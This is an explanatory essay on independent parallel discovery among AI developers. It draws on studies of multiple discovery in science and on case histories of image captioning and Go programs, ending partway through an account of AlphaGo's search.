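# Independent parallel discovery of key techniques among AI developers

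## What independent discovery means and why it matters for AI leads

Independent discovery means reaching a result without learning it, or the key step to it, from another party that already had it. Scholars of science call a discovery that two or more parties make independently a "multiple" and one that only a single party makes a "singleton". The sociologist Robert K. Merton held that multiples are the normal case. AI developers often arrive at the same technique within months of each other. OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long line of reasoning before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, four months later. This is parallel discovery, the same result at about the same time, but the timing leaves open whether the later developer worked independently. A rival may catch up because knowledge leaks or because it would have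 found the technique anyway.

How much secrecy can extend a lead depends on how often rivals discover techniques independently. A lead is the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it, and a leak is any transfer of unpublished technical knowledge from one developer to another. If a single rival obtains a secret through leaks at a steady rate of *l* per year and discovers it alone at a steady rate of *r* per year, the average lead is 1/(*l* + *r*) years. An average lead of four months therefore means that *l* + *r* = 3. Stopping every leak would extend that lead to about four and a half months if *r* is 2.7, but to ten years if *r* is 0.1. An outsider who sees only the four-month lead cannot tell which case applies.

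The rediscovery rate, *r*, is, for small values, the chance per year that someone else finds an idea without learning it from the first finder. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy uses 10 per cent as an illustrative figure for an important scientific idea, and infers something like 2 to 3 per cent for an ordinary paper. He reads the evidence as suggesting that when people can see an idea's importance in advance, many others would have found it if the first finder hadn't, but that few would have found other ideas. AI developers mostly pursue goals that all of them can see, with far more money than a typical academic field, so one would expect their rates for the big ideas to be well above 10 per cent. But Clancy's evidence comes from academic papers and patents, and applies to companies only by analogy.

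People who write about AI security disagree about how much leaks matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that America's trillions of investment count for nothing if China or others can steal a model or the key algorithmic secrets behind it. For the secrets, that conclusion assumes that China would not soon discover them itself. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give each technical insight a "shelf life", which depends partly on how long another party would need to discover it independently. They expect some insights to confer an advantage for weeks and others for years.

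A much smaller estimate of what insiders know comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders guess that the private knowledge an employee picks up at a frontier company (one that builds the most capable models of its day) is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The guess is a poor guide to what a training recipe is worth to a competitor, because it concerns information useful for safety and Buck already hears a good deal from friends inside the companies.

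### How developers build a language model

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is a neural network that estimates which token, a whole word or a fragment of one, comes next in a text. It writes by producing one token, adding it to the text and starting again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. When a transformer processes a token, it draws on other tokens in the passage and relies more on the relevant ones, so it can connect a pronoun with a name several pages earlier.

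Developers train such a model in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns grammar, facts and general skills by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples to fit it to a purpose such as answering questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without example answers, and a scoring rule rates each attempt, for instance by checking whether the solution to an equation is right. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

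Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the standard approximation

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

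Some developers release open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download. A rival can run such a model, inspect its structure and train it further, although the developer often keeps the training data and parts of the method private. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and it requires access only to those outputs. For example, a developer might put a million questions to a strong model and fine-tune a weaker model on the answers.

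### Ideas, methods and capabilities

Two developers can have "the same" thing in three senses, and it is easy to prove one and then claim another. They may share an idea, such as using reinforcement learning to teach a language model to reason at length before answering. Such an idea can be stated in a sentence. Participants in the RAND study's workshop thought that even the transformer's central mechanism was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

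A working method consists of an idea and everything needed to make it work, including the data, the settings, the code and the order of the steps. Some methods can still be stated briefly. In 2022 Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which developers can use to decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before the paper came out. If so, three developers had the method, but the public record credits only one. Buck and Anders's account leaves open how the other two came to know it. Other methods are much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a complete training pipeline that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to convey in conversation.

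The third sense is a capability in a product. Google and OpenAI each offer an assistant called Deep Research, which searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report with references. Customers can see that the two products do the same job, but they learn very little about whether both use the same method.

Matching capabilities are the weakest evidence of the three, because a rival can match a capability without a leak or a discovery of its own. Mertens and colleagues collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, from progress shared across the field, and from the particular developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The training compute of the top models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000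 over the period, while shared technical progress was worth a factor of 7.5. On these numbers, a rival can get most of the way to the leader's score by buying enough chips and reading the published literature.

Their data also show a good deal of private know-how. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of a unit of compute as small developers did, mostly with models well below the frontier. The best model in the final period was GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, so the finding is mainly about gains from larger pretraining runs and doesn't settle how much techniques like the one behind o1 matter.

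Falling costs, like growing budgets, put a given level of performance within reach of more developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training a network to classify images at 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They use the term "access effect" for the way better chips and algorithms let more developers afford the same performance. These improvements also raise the performance the biggest spender can reach, so the leader may stay ahead even as others reach its earlier level.

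### A scale of independence

Independence is a matter of degree, depending on what the later developer had from the earlier one. In the extreme case it had nothing. Clean examples are rare, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener described one from the Second World War in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. The same integral equation came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy rules kept the projects apart, so it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries to get the result to everyone who needed it. Wiener put the delay at six months to a year, probably more, and complained that secrecy had harmed his own side more than a leak was likely to. Even here the projects had something in common, since the equation was of a type that Wiener had helped to solve.

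In the next category, shared published ancestry, two developers read the same papers and each takes a further step alone. This is as close to full independence as modern AI gets, because practically every language-model developer starts from the 2017 transformer paper and the literature that grew out of it. Whether the result counts as independent depends on how large the last step was. If the papers already contained nearly all of the technique, it is unremarkable for two developers to complete it within a few months of each other.

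An existence proof is the knowledge that something can be done, gained from seeing a rival do it. Wiener thought this was the one real secret of the atomic bomb, and that the United States gave it away by using the weapon. He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer", and he expected capable scientists anywhere to follow within a few years by "quasi-independent realization". The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, but the mechanism is plausible. Much research spending goes to approaches that fail, and managers are reluctant to fund a search that may find nothing. A rival's launch removes that worry by showing that a working approach exists.

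Sometimes the general principle gets through as well, but without the details. Anthropologists call this stimulus diffusion, an idea that the encyclopedia article *Diffusion, Cultural* credits to Alfred Kroeber. The textbook case, described in *Writing* (Jordan, 2017), is Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who saw that white settlers communicated by marks on paper. He knew no English and had no idea how its letters worked, but he built his own system, in which each sign stands for a syllable. The sign that looks like a K, for example, is read "tso". He got the idea of writing from the settlers and worked out the method himself. A developer is in much the same position when it hears that another developer is doing reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, then spends months finding a way to make that work.

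Discovery is less independent when a developer learns leaked details of a rival's work, such as settings, code, the make-up of the training data, or the news that an obvious approach is a dead end. It is least independent when the developer distils a rival's model by training on its outputs. Distillation passes on a capability but can leave the method behind it unknown. Buck and Anders suspect that many open-weights models owe a substantial part of their quality to distillation. If so, test scores make their developers' own techniques look closer to the leaders' than they are.

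Most AI cases fall in the middle of this scale, among shared ancestors, existence proofs and half-known principles. Developers almost never work in total isolation, because they read the same literature and watch each other's launches. Stealing a complete method is also difficult, and proving the theft is even more so. A single model can occupy several positions on the scale. Its basic design may come from published papers, the decision to build it from a competitor's announcement, and part of its training data from answers generated by a competitor's model.

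Dates alone do not show how two parties came to the same idea. The earliest known writing in Mesopotamia and in Egypt is from about the same time, before 3000 BC, and Jordan reports that scholars find the timing too close for coincidence and suspect that one people got the idea from the other. Historians of science have looked at equally close dates, such as those of Newton's and Leibniz's work on calculus, and concluded that the idea was in the air. Which conclusion people draw depends on what they already believe about contact between the parties. With AI models, the dates themselves are also uncertain. A developer can have a model internally well before releasing it, so the developer that releases second may have had its model first. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

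### How knowledge passes between developers

Diffusion, the spread of a technique from its first discoverer, happens through several channels. Most of it used to happen through published papers, but companies now publish less. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that leading companies were asking staff to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that algorithmic insights increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, whatever their contracts require. Products also reveal some information to their users. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders could easily notice the concept of reasoning models, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Suppliers and contractors, including those who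 sell data or computing services to several developers, see parts of each customer's work. People also share information at conferences, at parties and with friends. Buck says that he often gets "great gossip" about one AI company from people who work at another, and that researchers occasionally tell him things that look like leaks of important proprietary information.

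## Theories and counts of multiple discovery, 1922 to 2025

The belief that most discoveries would have been made by someone else anyway is much older than AI. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at roughly the same time. They concluded that an invention will come once its preconditions exist, and that no single inventor is essential. Familiar cases include Darwin and Wallace on natural selection, and Bell and Gray, who applied for telephone patents almost simultaneously.

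Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that the theory of multiple discovery had itself been discovered independently more than once. Comte, Engels and Einstein had each proposed versions of it, and Francis Bacon had written down some of its main elements about 350 years earlier. Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Scientists who have never met then respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". AI developers fit this description well, since they read the same papers and compete for the same customers.

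Merton's boldest claim, made in the earlier paper "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), was that singletons, rather than multiples, need special explanation. He had collected 264 multiples for the paper. He argued that most singletons are forestalled multiples, in which one scientist publishes first, others close to the same result read the paper and give up, and the history books record a single discoverer.

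According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton took scientists' concern for priority as evidence that someone else would make a discovery if they didn't. But this concern shows what scientists fear, and they may fear it too much. The case of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, is better evidence. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton noted that many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and that other scientists made them again. Nobody could have abandoned a project after reading results that Cavendish never published, so his notebooks work as a small natural experiment, though they cover only one scientist's work.

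The claim is also hard to refute, because one can always suppose that a lone discoverer had rivals who quietly gave up. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible" (quoted in Whitty, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2018). A fair test needs a record of the people who came second, which few fields have.

### Multiples as a product of chance

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, offered a model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that needs no special forces at all. He pictured a crowd of blindfolded people who each reach into a tree and take hold of an apple at random. Some apples attract two or three hands and others none, although nobody planned it that way. The Poisson distribution, a formula for counting rare events that happen independently of each other, gives the proportions. If ideas have μ finders on average, the chance that a particular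 idea has exactly k finders is

P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) / k!

The formula suits cases where many people try and each has a small chance of success. If a hundred teams each have a 1 per cent chance, μ equals 1. Then 36.8 per cent of ideas have no finder, 36.8 per cent have one, 18.4 per cent have two, 6.1 per cent have three and 1.9 per cent have four or more. Multiples therefore make up 26.4 per cent of all ideas, found or not, and about 42 per cent (26.4 out of 63.2) of the ideas that someone found.

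Price's model and Merton's hypothesis both predict many multiples, but they differ on singletons and on whether discoveries are inevitable. In the model, 58 per cent of discoveries are singletons, and chance is enough to explain them. More than a third of the available ideas are never found, so discovery is far from inevitable. The results depend heavily on μ, the average number of finders per idea. Multiples make up only 5 per cent of discoveries when μ is 0.1, and 69 per cent when it is 2.

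Nobody can measure μ directly, because nobody can list the ideas that no one had. Researchers can instead estimate it from the sizes of the groups, since the formula implies μ/3 triplets for every doublet. One triplet for every three doublets would suggest an average of about 1. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton took this approach much further than Price. According to Li, Lin and Wu's *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), he spent a decade searching by hand and assembled 1,434 multiples, the largest such collection. He argued that chance could account for the pattern, which earlier writers had attributed to the spirit of the age.

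In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected to the Poisson formula's assumption that one person's success leaves everybody else's chances unchanged. Scientists communicate, and news of a discovery discourages others from attempting it, so the chance of a second discovery should fall once the first is published. The objection is serious because models with different assumptions about communication can produce the same mixture of doublets and triplets while implying different numbers of ideas that nobody finds, so a good fit to a list of multiples is no evidence that 36.8 per cent of ideas go unfound.

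Among AI developers, communication may create multiples as well as prevent them, because news that a technique exists can persuade a company to start searching for it. Multiples created this way are not fully independent.

### What counts as the same discovery

Lists of multiples depend on someone deciding that two results are the same. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in the 1960s that many entries share a general name but are different inventions. In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter rule under which a writer would get credit for a discovery only if it was the central message of the work. Someone who made the same point in passing, without seeing that it mattered, would not count as a co-discoverer.

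The conservation of energy is a standard entry on lists of multiple discoveries, but Whitty quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought that none of its discoverers had found the same thing at the same time. Kuhn saw a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the experiments and concepts from which others soon put the theory together. Labels in AI, such as "deep research", are at least as loose as "conservation of energy".

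Mathematics is a better place to look for true multiples, because a theorem has an exact statement. Whitty collected dozens of cases, and in many of them the co-discoverers had a great deal in common. Two mathematicians separately proved the prime number theorem in 1896, following a plan Riemann had laid out in 1859. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman separately proved a conjecture from 1926, both using the same inequality from geometry. At least three independent proofs of a result about algebraic structures called Moufang loops appeared around 2003, all relying on a 70-page classification from 1987. Whitty calls such a shared source an "unlocking idea".

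Some co-discoverers knew each other. When Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson proved the same theorem in algebra, they were in close contact and worked at the same institution. Whitty's best example of independent discovery is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence useful for adding up powers of whole numbers. They appeared in posthumous works by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who examined possible contacts between the two cultures concluded that this was a genuine coincidence.

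Whitty also suggests that multiples become rarer when a result requires "big machinery", meaning a large body of difficult theory that few people have mastered. In 1998 Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, proved a conjecture about colouring graphs with methods that only a small, well-coordinated group used. Whitty thinks the chance of someone else proving it that year was very remote. If the same is true of AI, techniques that require a huge computing cluster and years of engineering should have fewer independent discoverers than ideas that people can test on a few chips.

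More fundamentally, lists of famous cases don't show how often multiple discovery happens. Clancy points out that they prove only that it is possible, because their compilers never surveyed ideas with only one discoverer. A list of techniques that several AI developers found independently has the same flaw, because it leaves out those that only one developer found. Outsiders may also never hear of techniques that stayed secret.

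### How often scientists find the same thing

Measuring the rate of multiple discovery requires starting with a whole population of ideas and checking how many had more than one discoverer. Clancy gathered five attempts to do this, by Hagstrom (1974), Hill and Stein (2020), Painter and colleagues (2020), Bikard (2020), and Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020).

| Study | Population | Share with more than one finder |
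|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Current projects of 1,947 academics in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
| Bikard | 29.3 million biomedical papers | About 0.04%, certainly too low |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | 6.3 million successful US patent applications | 0.02% |

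Hagstrom asked mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had "anticipated" their work, or "scooped" them in current terms. Only 1.2 per cent reported this for their current project. Clancy doubles this figure, assuming the average project was half finished. Sixty-three per cent said it had happened to them at least once in their careers. The two answers are compatible, since a scientist with a 2.5 per cent risk on each project would have a 63 per cent chance of being anticipated at least once in about 39 projects.

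The protein study has the best design because it comes close to supplying the record needed to test Merton's hypothesis. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and normally deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before they publish. The deposit usually stays confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had completed the same work without relying on either team's memory. They defined "the same" fairly broadly, to include closely related proteins. But the data bank does not record teams that gave up before they had a structure to deposit, so some forestalled multiples are still missing.

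Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers used. These words were usually signs of a concept borrowed from another field. For 197 of them, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year, but some of those papers shared an author, and Clancy thinks the share of words introduced independently is closer to 2 or 3 per cent. This counts people who noticed the same useful concept in another field, which is easier than inventing one.

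Bikard identified "idea twins", papers that later authors regularly cite together in the same brackets. His 10,927 pairs look convincing, since the paired papers tend to have similar texts and often appeared back to back in one journal issue. But his method can detect a pair only if both papers have enough citations and the full text of at least three papers citing them together is available. The low share in the table therefore reflects this filter as much as the frequency of multiples. Clancy could not tell how many papers would pass the filter. If one paper in ten could, the pairs would amount to about 0.4 per cent of the eligible papers, but if only one in a hundred could, they would amount to nearly 4 per cent.

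The patent figure comes from "interference" proceedings in the United States. Until 2013 the country gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied first. When two parties applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an interference to decide who had invented it first. The office issued 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014. Even if every one involved a true multiple, that is about one multiple for every 4,700 successful applications.

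Patents also allow a rough estimate of later reinvention. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of a large sample of patents when rejecting a later application as not new. Many of those overlaps were partial, and after allowing for this, Clancy estimates that at most 8 per cent of patents are reinvented over a decade, or 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on the number because it includes applicants who had copied and hoped the examiner would not notice, and leaves out inventors who searched the records, found the earlier patent and stopped.

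All of these counts are far below the 42 per cent in the Poisson example. If the Poisson model held for proteins, a share of 2.9 per cent would imply an average of 0.06 finders per structure.

### Why important ideas are different

Clancy then uses the chance of a tie to estimate the chance that someone else would eventually find an idea if its first finder had dropped it. Suppose a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3 per cent risk of being scooped. If the same risk continues every year afterwards, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 per cent. If the project takes two years, the annual risk is smaller and the chance rises to between 74 and 82 per cent, so on either assumption the typical paper's idea would probably go unpublished for at least 20 years.

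This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is hard to check. Once a result is public, the people best able to rediscover it have read it, so long-run evidence comes mainly from periods when barriers such as war or the Iron Curtain divided scientists. The calculation also treats all ideas alike, but Clancy has good evidence that they differ.

The best evidence again comes from proteins. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts that scientists knew before they began, such as how many papers already dealt with the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More teams worked on the structures with higher predicted citations. The most popular cluster of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Because the prediction uses only earlier information, the interest of several teams can't have raised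 it. Papers on proteins with more than one finder also received more citations in five years, 26 against 17 for the others, but some of the extra citations may come from the attention that a race attracts.

Studies in other fields found a similar pattern. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work had more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even after he allowed for how much they published. Valuable patents, as measured by factors such as citations and whether the owner kept renewing them, were more likely to block someone's later application.

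So an average of 2 or 3 per cent may combine a very low rate for most ideas with a high rate for a few. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it goes 20 years without being rediscovered falls to 12 per cent. Nobody has measured that 10 per cent rate, but it is plausible because it is only about four times the average, and the difference in crowding between popular and typical proteins is much larger than that.

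Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being lost are those that look unpromising but turn out to be important, since few people try them. In AI, for example, an odd adjustment that makes training much more stable could have only one discoverer for years.

### The disruption index and the long tail

Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's hypothesis on a much larger scale, using citations in place of historians' judgements. Their tool is the disruption index, which measures how far later authors cite a paper without also citing the older work it drew on. For a given paper,

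D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both it and its references, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. If these are 70, 10 and 120, D is 60/200, or 0.3. The index runs from −1 to 1, and most papers score close to zero because they cite classics that remain far better known than they are.

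Li and colleagues argue that a high score means the paper has displaced its most-cited reference as the standard work on a problem. In support, they found that papers with very high scores shared a field with that reference 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent for random pairs. They then selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted papers as multiples if they displaced the same reference. For example, Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper count as multiples because both reformulated results that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931.

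The group sizes had a long tail, with many more large groups than a Poisson distribution predicts. With an average of one finder per idea, a Poisson process would give ten or more finders to only about one idea in nine million. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434 and 880 from the Protein Data Bank. These three collections support the finding without relying on the disruption index.

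One would expect a long tail if ideas differ greatly in how many people pursue them. Suppose that 99 ideas in 100 have an average of 0.05 finders and the remaining one has an average of 2. That one idea then produces about 83 per cent of the multiples. But contact between scientists could also produce a long tail, if the first success draws others to the same approach. One therefore can't tell from the sizes of the groups whether their members searched independently or followed the first success.

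Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions. The long tail doesn't establish this, because it describes only how multiples divide into small and large groups, not how many breakthroughs had a single discoverer.

A shared displaced reference shows that two papers addressed the same earlier work, but not that they were independent. The second author may have read the first paper, and the rule as Li and colleagues describe it sets no limit on the years between the two. They present Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA and Franklin and Gosling's paper of the same year as separate discoveries that displaced the same mistaken model, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's unpublished X-ray data. They also list Turing's paper as displacing Gödel's in one place and Church's in another, which would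 make it a successor to Church's work rather than a co-discovery. They even head their main chart with the statement that multiple discoveries "are not independent". By this method, a paper that copied a rival's technique could count as a co-discovery if later authors cited it and stopped citing the earlier work.

The index also misses some real multiples, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). In November 1974 two teams of physicists, under Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle on the same day. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue and cited each other, so the index counted later work that cited both as relying on older work. The two papers scored −0.11 and −0.64, but would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without the mutual citations. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on the origin of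 mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because he cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the idea independently. A threshold of 0.2 would exclude Higgs's paper and the 1974 paper that would have scored 0.80 only because of these citations to co-discoverers.

Kim and colleagues built a different detector by training a model to place papers near each other when later research uses them in similar ways. They then looked for pairs of physics papers from the same year that were each other's closest neighbours, and found 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations by hand and classified 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications, which left 34 independent discoveries. To tell which were independent, Kim and colleagues had to read what the authors had written about each other's work.

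## Image captioning and Go, 2014 to 2016

In the autumn of 2014, at least four groups released programs that could describe a photograph in a sentence, all working in nearly the same way. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published its system with the University of California, Los Angeles in October. The University of Toronto and Google each published one in November, and Stanford University's paper appeared by early December.

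Each program joined an image network to a language network. The image network was convolutional, which means that it passes small filters across a picture to pick out local patterns such as edges, then combines these into larger patterns layer by layer. It turned the photograph into a list of numbers, and the language network turned the numbers into words. Google's team, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, used a recurrent network for the second part, which writes one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. They trained the whole system to make the human-written caption as probable as possible:

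log p(caption | image) = Σ log p(wₜ | image, w₁ … wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the caption's t-th word. On one standard collection of photographs, the best earlier system scored 25 on a measure of how many words a caption shares with human ones. Google's scored 59, and people score about 69.

The groups could have reached this design without talking to each other, because they were building on the same published work and had only a short step left to take. Vinyals and colleagues described their design as a combination of recent advances in computer vision and machine translation. In translation, one network already encoded a sentence as numbers and another wrote it out in the new language, so a captioning group could replace the first with an image network. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), by a team that included Richard Zemel and Yoshua Bengio, credits the surge of captioning work to better training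 of neural networks and to large collections of labelled images, both of which were public. The results were also close. A second paper called *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google tied for first place in a 2015 captioning contest with Microsoft Research, which was not one of the four groups.

At the time, an onlooker listed the four projects on an internet forum and asked whether they were a case of multiple discovery and whether something similar might happen with AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work). The discussion also covered how independent the projects could be, given that the papers cited many of the same works and the researchers probably shared recent academic ancestors.

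The board game Go is a more informative case because Go programs can play each other, which shows how much two similar methods differ in strength.

### How a program plays Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) gives two common explanations for why Go was harder for computers than chess. A Go player has 361 possible opening moves and still has hundreds of choices until late in the game, compared with around fifty in chess. It is also hard to tell who is ahead in Go, because counting the stones helps little, whereas counting the pieces is a reasonable start in chess.

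Monte Carlo tree search, the standard method in 2014, avoids judging positions directly and plays games out to the end instead. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that it has already examined, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined, it adds that position to its tree.
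3. From there it plays to the end of the game, choosing moves at random or by a quick rule of thumb. This is a playout, or rollout.
4. It adds the result to the record of every position along the path.

For the first step, many programs use a rule called UCT, which gives each move the score

w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w the number of those that it won, N the number of playouts from the position as a whole, and c a constant that controls how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1, one move has won 60 of 100 playouts and the only other has won 4 of 10. The first scores 0.82 and the second 1.09, so the program tries the second move next, because it knows so little about it.

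A move-prediction network indicates which moves are worth examining. It treats the board as a small image with several layers, such as one marking the player's own stones and another marking the opponent's, and outputs a probability for each of the 361 points. Researchers train it on positions from games between strong human players, adjusting the weights so that the move the human chose becomes more probable.

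With 200 legal moves at every turn, there are about 10²³ ways to play the next ten moves. Considering only the network's ten highest-rated moves each time reduces this to 10¹⁰.

### The move predictors of December 2014

Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained networks that predicted 41.1 and 44.4 per cent of expert moves in two collections of games. The best earlier result they knew of was 41 per cent, on games by strong amateurs. Their program consistently beat the well-known traditional program GNU Go without looking ahead. In the same month, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reported 55 per cent with a larger, 12-layer network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Two of the paper's four authors worked at DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought that year.

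This pair is a convincing case of independent discovery. Maddison and colleagues say in a footnote that they learned only after doing their research that Clark and Storkey had independently adopted a similar approach. This is only one team's account, but the differences between the designs support it. Clark and Storkey hid the previous moves from their network, in case it merely learned to play near the latest stone, while Maddison and colleagues included how recently each stone had been played. Both teams did have a common starting point in a small network from 2008, which Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair had trained to predict about 34 per cent of expert moves, and Sutskever was also an author of the Maddison paper. The success of deep networks at recognising images gave researchers a reason to try a bigger one.

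Maddison and colleagues also combined their network with a tree search. The network took 0.15 seconds to assess a batch of 128 positions, too slow for a search running about 47,000 playouts a second, so they let the search continue and added the network's output when it arrived. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combination beat the network alone in 87 per cent of games. Clark and Storkey had suggested something similar, using learned patterns to discard most moves and searching only the rest. The idea of combining a network with search was therefore public from December 2014.

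### DarkForest

Facebook's researchers got the central idea by reading about it, partly in a paper that DeepMind staff had helped to write. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had been developing a Go program called DarkForest since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, which they released in November 2015, presented DarkForest as an extension of the two papers from the previous December and compared it with the Maddison network throughout.

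DarkForest's main new step was to train the network to predict the next three moves instead of one. The best network had 12 layers and took about two weeks to train on four graphics processors. It predicted moves with 57 per cent accuracy, only about two percentage points higher than Maddison's, but it played far better. Without any search, the Maddison network won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program running 100,000 playouts per move, while the strongest DarkForest network won 73.7 per cent.

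The strongest network alone beat a weaker setting of Pachi in 94.3 per cent of games. Adding a search of 1,000 playouts lowered its win rate to 80.4 per cent, while a search of 5,000 playouts raised it to 95.5 per cent. Tian and Zhu suspected that a short search improved the network's local fighting but worsened its whole-board play.

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale above that. Without search, DarkForest played at 1 to 2 dan on KGS, a public Go server. Tian and Zhu admitted they were "still way behind" commercial programs such as Zen and Crazy Stone, which had reached 6 dan there with tree search. DarkForest later held 5 dan on KGS.

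### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo began with the same kind of move predictor, which its designers called a policy network and trained on about 28 million positions from human games on KGS. It predicted 57.0 per cent of the human moves, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025). DeepMind then went three steps further than Facebook.

The first was self-play. A copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and training adjusted its weights after each game in proportion to

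z × ∇ log p(a | s),

where p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s, ∇ stands for the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and z is +1 after a win and −1 after a loss. Moves from won games therefore become more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the original in 80 per cent of games.

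The second was the value network, which estimates the probable winner from the position alone. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from the improved network's games against itself. It took each position from a different game, because successive positions in one game are so similar that the network would have memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Maddison and colleagues noted in 2014 that many researchers had thought such evaluation impossible to learn.

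AlphaGo's search used both kinds of network. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, the policy network trained on human games guided the choice of moves to explore, which narrowed the search. At each new position the program then combined the value network's estimate, v, with the result of one quick playout, z:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z.

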